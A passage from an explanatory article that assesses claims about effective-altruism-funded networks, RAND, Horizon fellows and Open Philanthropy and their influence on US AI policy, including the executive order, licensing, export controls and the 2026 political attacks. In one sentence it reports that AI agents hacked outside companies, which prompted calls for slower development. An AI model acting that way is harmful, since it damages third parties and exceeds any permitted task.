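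The reported drafts, which came from RAND employees, are therefore the better evidence, and they make this the strongest of the cases for authorship by an outside organisation. Cruz's account contains no evidence that a Horizon fellow helped write the order.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A RAND paper that Cruz quoted had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and had suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

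### Alstott's licensing proposal

Alstott had earlier tried to interest Congress in a stronger measure, the licensing of advanced AI. On April 19, 2023, he emailed a detailed licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder. The plan aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties.

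He also wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it wasn't final. Keeping a draft private is reasonable, but 40 congressional staffers is a wide audience for a draft. Keeping it private also meant that members of the public who disagreed with the proposal could not respond while staffers were reading it.

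Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley later included licensing in their framework for AI legislation. By then Matheny and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing too. Alstott clearly gave advice, but the senators could have got the idea from any of the people who suggested it, or from several. No public evidence links Alstott's text to theirs. Congress did not pass the framework, and the executive order required companies to report on their models but not to get a licence.

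Alstott testified before the Senate that September. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His reaction is evidence that the warnings affected at least one legislator, though not that they changed the law.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted chip exports through several rules, which accounts of the network's influence sometimes conflate. In October 2022, the Commerce Department limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule that would have controlled AI chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025 but did not repeal the 2022 controls.

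Buchanan has the clearest connection to Biden's policy. The news site Semafor, cited by the Washington Examiner, called him "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports. But he did that work as a White House official whose job was to help write policy. Matheny had left the White House four months before the 2022 controls came out. In October 2023, he claimed that RAND's research had "informed" new controls. The Commerce Department tightened the 2022 controls that month, so he was probably referring to that update.

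The Examiner also reported that Anthropic had urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and paid for most of CSET. The newspaper conceded that these ties don't show that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's views, and that donors often back people who already agree with them. National security hawks with no connection to effective altruism also wanted the controls.

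Horizon fellows also worked on export controls. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee spent time "supporting export controls". Another, a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them, studied whether the controls could reduce risks from the combination of AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism.

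The GAIN AI Act is a weaker example. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during the fellowship his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about NVIDIA's dealings with China. His office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The fellow worked there at about the time of the bill, but there is no evidence of what the fellow advised or wrote. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version in December 2025.

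## What did Politico and later critics allege, and how well do the charges stand up?

Much of the public criticism of EA-linked policy work in Washington goes back to Brendan Bordelon, a reporter at Politico. Between October 2023 and May 2024, he wrote a series of articles about the money behind AI policy, and Senator Ted Cruz later drew on them for an inquiry.

### The Politico series

In the first article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on October 13, 2023, Bordelon traced Open Philanthropy's funding to Horizon fellows and think tanks, and quoted the critics who made most of the charges that people still repeat. Seven weeks later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were also helping to pay for congressional staff.

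In mid-December Bordelon wrote about RAND's part in the AI executive order, and obtained a recording of a meeting where RAND employees raised concerns about the think tank's AI work. Schreckinger (2023) then interviewed Bordelon for *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, and Bordelon said even critics thought that most of the people involved were "true believers" in the danger. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, published at the end of the month, was about the newcomers' culture. In February 2024 Bordelon wrote about the first registered lobbyists for the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, and in May about the technology companies lobbying against strict rules.

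The reporting on money holds up well because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and the organisations confirmed the main facts. The article on culture holds up less well. In it, an anonymous biosecurity researcher called the movement's arrival "an epic infiltration", and Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called EA a "cult" whose members tended to go by three initials. Other sources mentioned a group house and polyamory, which have little to do with whether anyone's advice on AI was sound.

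### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected more to the secrecy. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the source of the money, and compared it to a hypothetical case in which the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC used a seemingly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

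Open Philanthropy did have close ties to AI companies. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. When Bordelon wrote, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.

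Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the funders or their grantees, and said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

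The transfer largely dispels the suspicion that Moskovitz wanted to get richer. But the philanthropy still benefits when Anthropic does well, because a charity that holds the company's shares then has more to give away. Skaggs's demand for disclosure is also still reasonable despite the replies, since the Senate's forms don't reveal Horizon's donors. Stretton, however, exaggerated in saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". One fellow had come straight from OpenAI, but Bordelon gave no example of a fellow doing a company's bidding.

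The December article on fellowships compared Horizon's programme with one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices that October. Those offices included Martin Heinrich's and Mike Rounds's, which already had Horizon fellows. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the AAAS programme's money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had proposed the programme over dinner and helped raise the funds. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows, much as Horizon said of its own donors.

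Stretton made the same objection to AAAS, where it is stronger because the companies themselves were paying. Horizon also gave AAAS $150,000 to help start its AI cohort. Google and Facebook had each had a named technology fellow through the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation. TechCongress, which began with money from LinkedIn's co-founder, had by then stopped taking corporate donations and relied on foundations such as Ford and Knight.

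The executive branch had similar arrangements. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) cited an earlier Politico report that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Horizon was therefore following a common practice, which is a poor defence if the practice is bad, but Congress has done little to make it unnecessary. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who studies Congress, told Transformer in *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that privately funded fellowships were broadly positive, and asked why Congress didn't just hire the experts itself.

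### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that the network's concerns were "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Raji feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

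RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Venkatasubramanian replied that Congress has a short attention span for technology, so advocates may get only "one shot", and it matters a great deal who sets the agenda at that moment.

There is some evidence that the agenda did shift. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that very few people were asking for rules on biased facial recognition. Connell said that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to describe problems as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first Open Philanthropy grant, in 2016, and that it did not work on existential threats. Several researchers would criticise Open Philanthropy only anonymously,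 for fear of losing money. But Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat on the record that effective altruism was not "particularly helpful" for AI policy.

It's harder to show that concern about catastrophic risk displaced any laws. Public Citizen complained in *Generative Influence* (2026) that Congress had still failed to regulate AI in any meaningful way by early 2026. If the people worried about extinction took Congress's one chance to regulate AI, they didn't get a law from it. Venkatasubramanian could answer that they wasted the chance, but that assumes a law on bias or privacy would otherwise have passed against the same industry opposition.

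Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, argued that both camps, which they called "doomers" and "ethicists", were losing to that opposition. They proposed measures that each camp could support for its own reasons. One was a public system for tracking AI incidents, which would record current harms and also give clues about how more powerful systems might fail. They also favoured outside audits and clear liability for developers. Arnold and Toner both worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded, so they had a reason to want peace between the camps. But they conceded that many doomers treated present harms as trivial. Their list shows that the two agendas are compatible in principle, though a congressional office with one AI aide still has to choose which to work on first.

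Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, defended the focus on catastrophe by pointing out that people had called its pandemic work speculative before Covid. He argued that data on disasters that haven't happened will always be limited, and that this is no reason to dismiss them. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that by September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had called for slower AI development after AI agents hacked outside companies. The hacks fell far short of extinction, but they and the calls for a slowdown make the "science fiction" label harder to defend than it was in 2023.

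### Licensing and the leading AI companies

Raji expected that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licensing would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and other incumbents. Some critics suspected that it was meant to do so.

Levine argued the reverse, saying that rules aimed at the most advanced models would put costs on companies that already had vast resources and give an advantage to start-ups building less dangerous systems, which would not bear those costs.

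Whether Levine or Raji is right depends mostly on where the law sets the threshold and which start-ups are being discussed. Under a high threshold, a small company building a modest medical chatbot would need no licence, as Levine said. Raji's argument holds for a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, which would need a licence and would spend a larger share of its budget than OpenAI on lawyers, audits and delays. Developers who publish their models openly have a further problem, because a licensing authority might forbid release altogether.

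The companies took different positions on licensing, which doesn't fit a simple story about motive. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it. But Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, was unenthusiastic, and its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, offered a more convincing explanation. He said many effective altruists think that "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer". If so, they would accept a more concentrated industry for the sake of safety, and the leading companies could benefit without anyone having planned it.

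### Did Horizon select for belief?

Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy said that neither organisation screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, that seemed to contradict this. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", and also that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to share any particular worldview. By October 2023, the language about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's programme page.

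The document and the denials can both be accurate, because someone can be interested in catastrophic risk without believing that catastrophe is likely. A sceptic who had spent years studying engineered pandemics would have met the criterion. Still, people who choose to study a danger usually take it more seriously than people who don't, so a programme that selects for interest will tend to select for belief too. Levine said that Open Philanthropy played no active role in screening fellows, even in the trial period, but the document suggests that Open Philanthropy helped describe whom the programme wanted.

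The charge is therefore partly right about 2022 and unproven for later cohorts. To settle it, someone would have to compare the views of applicants with those of the people Horizon chose. Because Horizon recruits partly from the movement, its fellows could lean towards the movement's concerns even if the selectors ignored applicants' beliefs.

### Had the network taken over Washington?

In May 2024, seven months after the headline about a takeover, Politico reported that industry lobbyists were gaining an advantage. IBM and Meta led a loose campaign that included Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that strict safety rules would let China take America's lead in AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path" and said that colleagues had become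 more realistic about the dangers.

Lieu, Obernolte's co-chair, had described himself as "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023 but now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Politico presented this as a sign of industry's success, though Lieu had already sounded unsure about existential threats in November 2023. Hanson had heard around the same time that effective altruists "were having trouble getting through" because they asked for huge changes. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, also rejected the idea that the movement had duped officials, since the Pentagon had worked on AI risks before effective altruists arrived.

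Industry had far more money for lobbying. The watchdog Open Secrets counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up more than 190% in a year, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Transformer reported that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Those totals cover lobbying on all subjects, not only AI. The Center for AI Policy spent roughly half a million dollars on lobbying over its whole existence.

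By early 2026 the companies were also preparing to spend heavily on elections. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a political group that received large donations from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed to have $125 million. Its affiliates had opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored an AI safety bill. Groups funded by Meta and Anthropic planned to spend $65 million and $20 million respectively. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reported that the White House wanted the leading AI companies to succeed, and that this had largely drowned out talk in Washington of regulating them.

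Politico's phrase "took over" was a defensible exaggeration about who held certain jobs in October 2023, when each of Chuck Schumer's three deputies on AI had a Horizon fellow. The phrase may never have accurately described who was winning the argument over AI policy, and if it did, it was out of date within months.

Effective altruists disagreed about how to take the coverage. Some thought hostile articles came with having influence. One complained that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as possibly nefarious, but this complaint overlooks Bordelon's article on company-funded fellows. Others, discussing a similar article about Britain, blamed the movement's preference for quietly persuading officials, which made the movement easy to portray as a conspiracy. One of them also thought it was wrong to guide society without broader participation. Several wanted to work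 with AI ethics researchers on shared problems, though others doubted that this would win over the harshest critics.

### Cruz's inquiry

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, turned Politico's reporting into a partisan dispute. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, he argued that staff on IPA assignments might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders, and named Moskovitz. On September 13 he wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, giving RAND two weeks to explain its role in the AI executive order, identify the employees involved and list the federal money it had received for work on AI or misinformation since January 2021. The committee published the letter.

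Cruz repeated the claim that the rules would protect established companies. He also accused RAND of helping the Biden administration to censor social media and described the order's safety standards as "woke", which the critics quoted in Politico had not done. He worried that Washington would do too much about misinformation and bias, the opposite of Raji's concern.

The letter supports some of these charges better than others. The Department of Homeland Security paid RAND for misinformation research under contracts from 2021 and 2022, but those contracts don't show that RAND had anyone's posts removed. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", though its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but VentureBeat had reported in January that Matheny left it at the end of 2023.

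### The attacks of September 2026

Two years later the Trump administration attacked the movement by name. After several AI leaders called for slower development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military.

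A memo against the movement also circulated in the White House that month. Its author, a Trump political adviser who did not work there, wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". The adviser counted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the network's builders. Amodei denies being a member, and his sister Daniela has said she doesn't identify with the term. Scribner noted, however, that Time had found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

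Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them. He acknowledged that AI safety now got the most emphasis but said, as Masley had, that more money went to global health. Jamil's *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), published in the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, cited $1.4 billion in donations to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives. Olvera, a former US diplomat, argued in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that many members, even in AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone.

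These replies correct the claim that the movement cares only about AI, but they don't address the administration's main argument, that safety rules would make the United States fall behind China. The attacks also didn't noticeably calm the public. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. One poll can't show what the campaign changed, but it suggests that the fear extends far beyond effective altruists.

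### Too close to the companies?

Other critics think the movement is too friendly to AI companies to restrain them. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the movement, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) and warned that the company's stock market listing would bring effective altruism billions of dollars. Gyauch-Lewis, a critic from the left, argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) that the movement had given Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth.

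The financial worry applies even if everyone involved is sincere. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, together with Anthropic's founders and employees, held about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would produce about $37 billion. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed about $7 billion in its whole history and expects to handle a good deal of the new money. TNW concluded that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A watchdog funded by such donations would lose income if it persuaded Congress to slow the companies down. Berger told Semafor in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", though a grantmaker risks little by saying so.

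In two cases, people with ties to the movement did oppose an AI company's wishes. In 2023, Matheny recommended licensing to Congress while Anthropic's co-founder was arguing against it. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. According to VentureBeat, all the board's non-employee members had connections to effective altruism. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had worked to remove him resigned.
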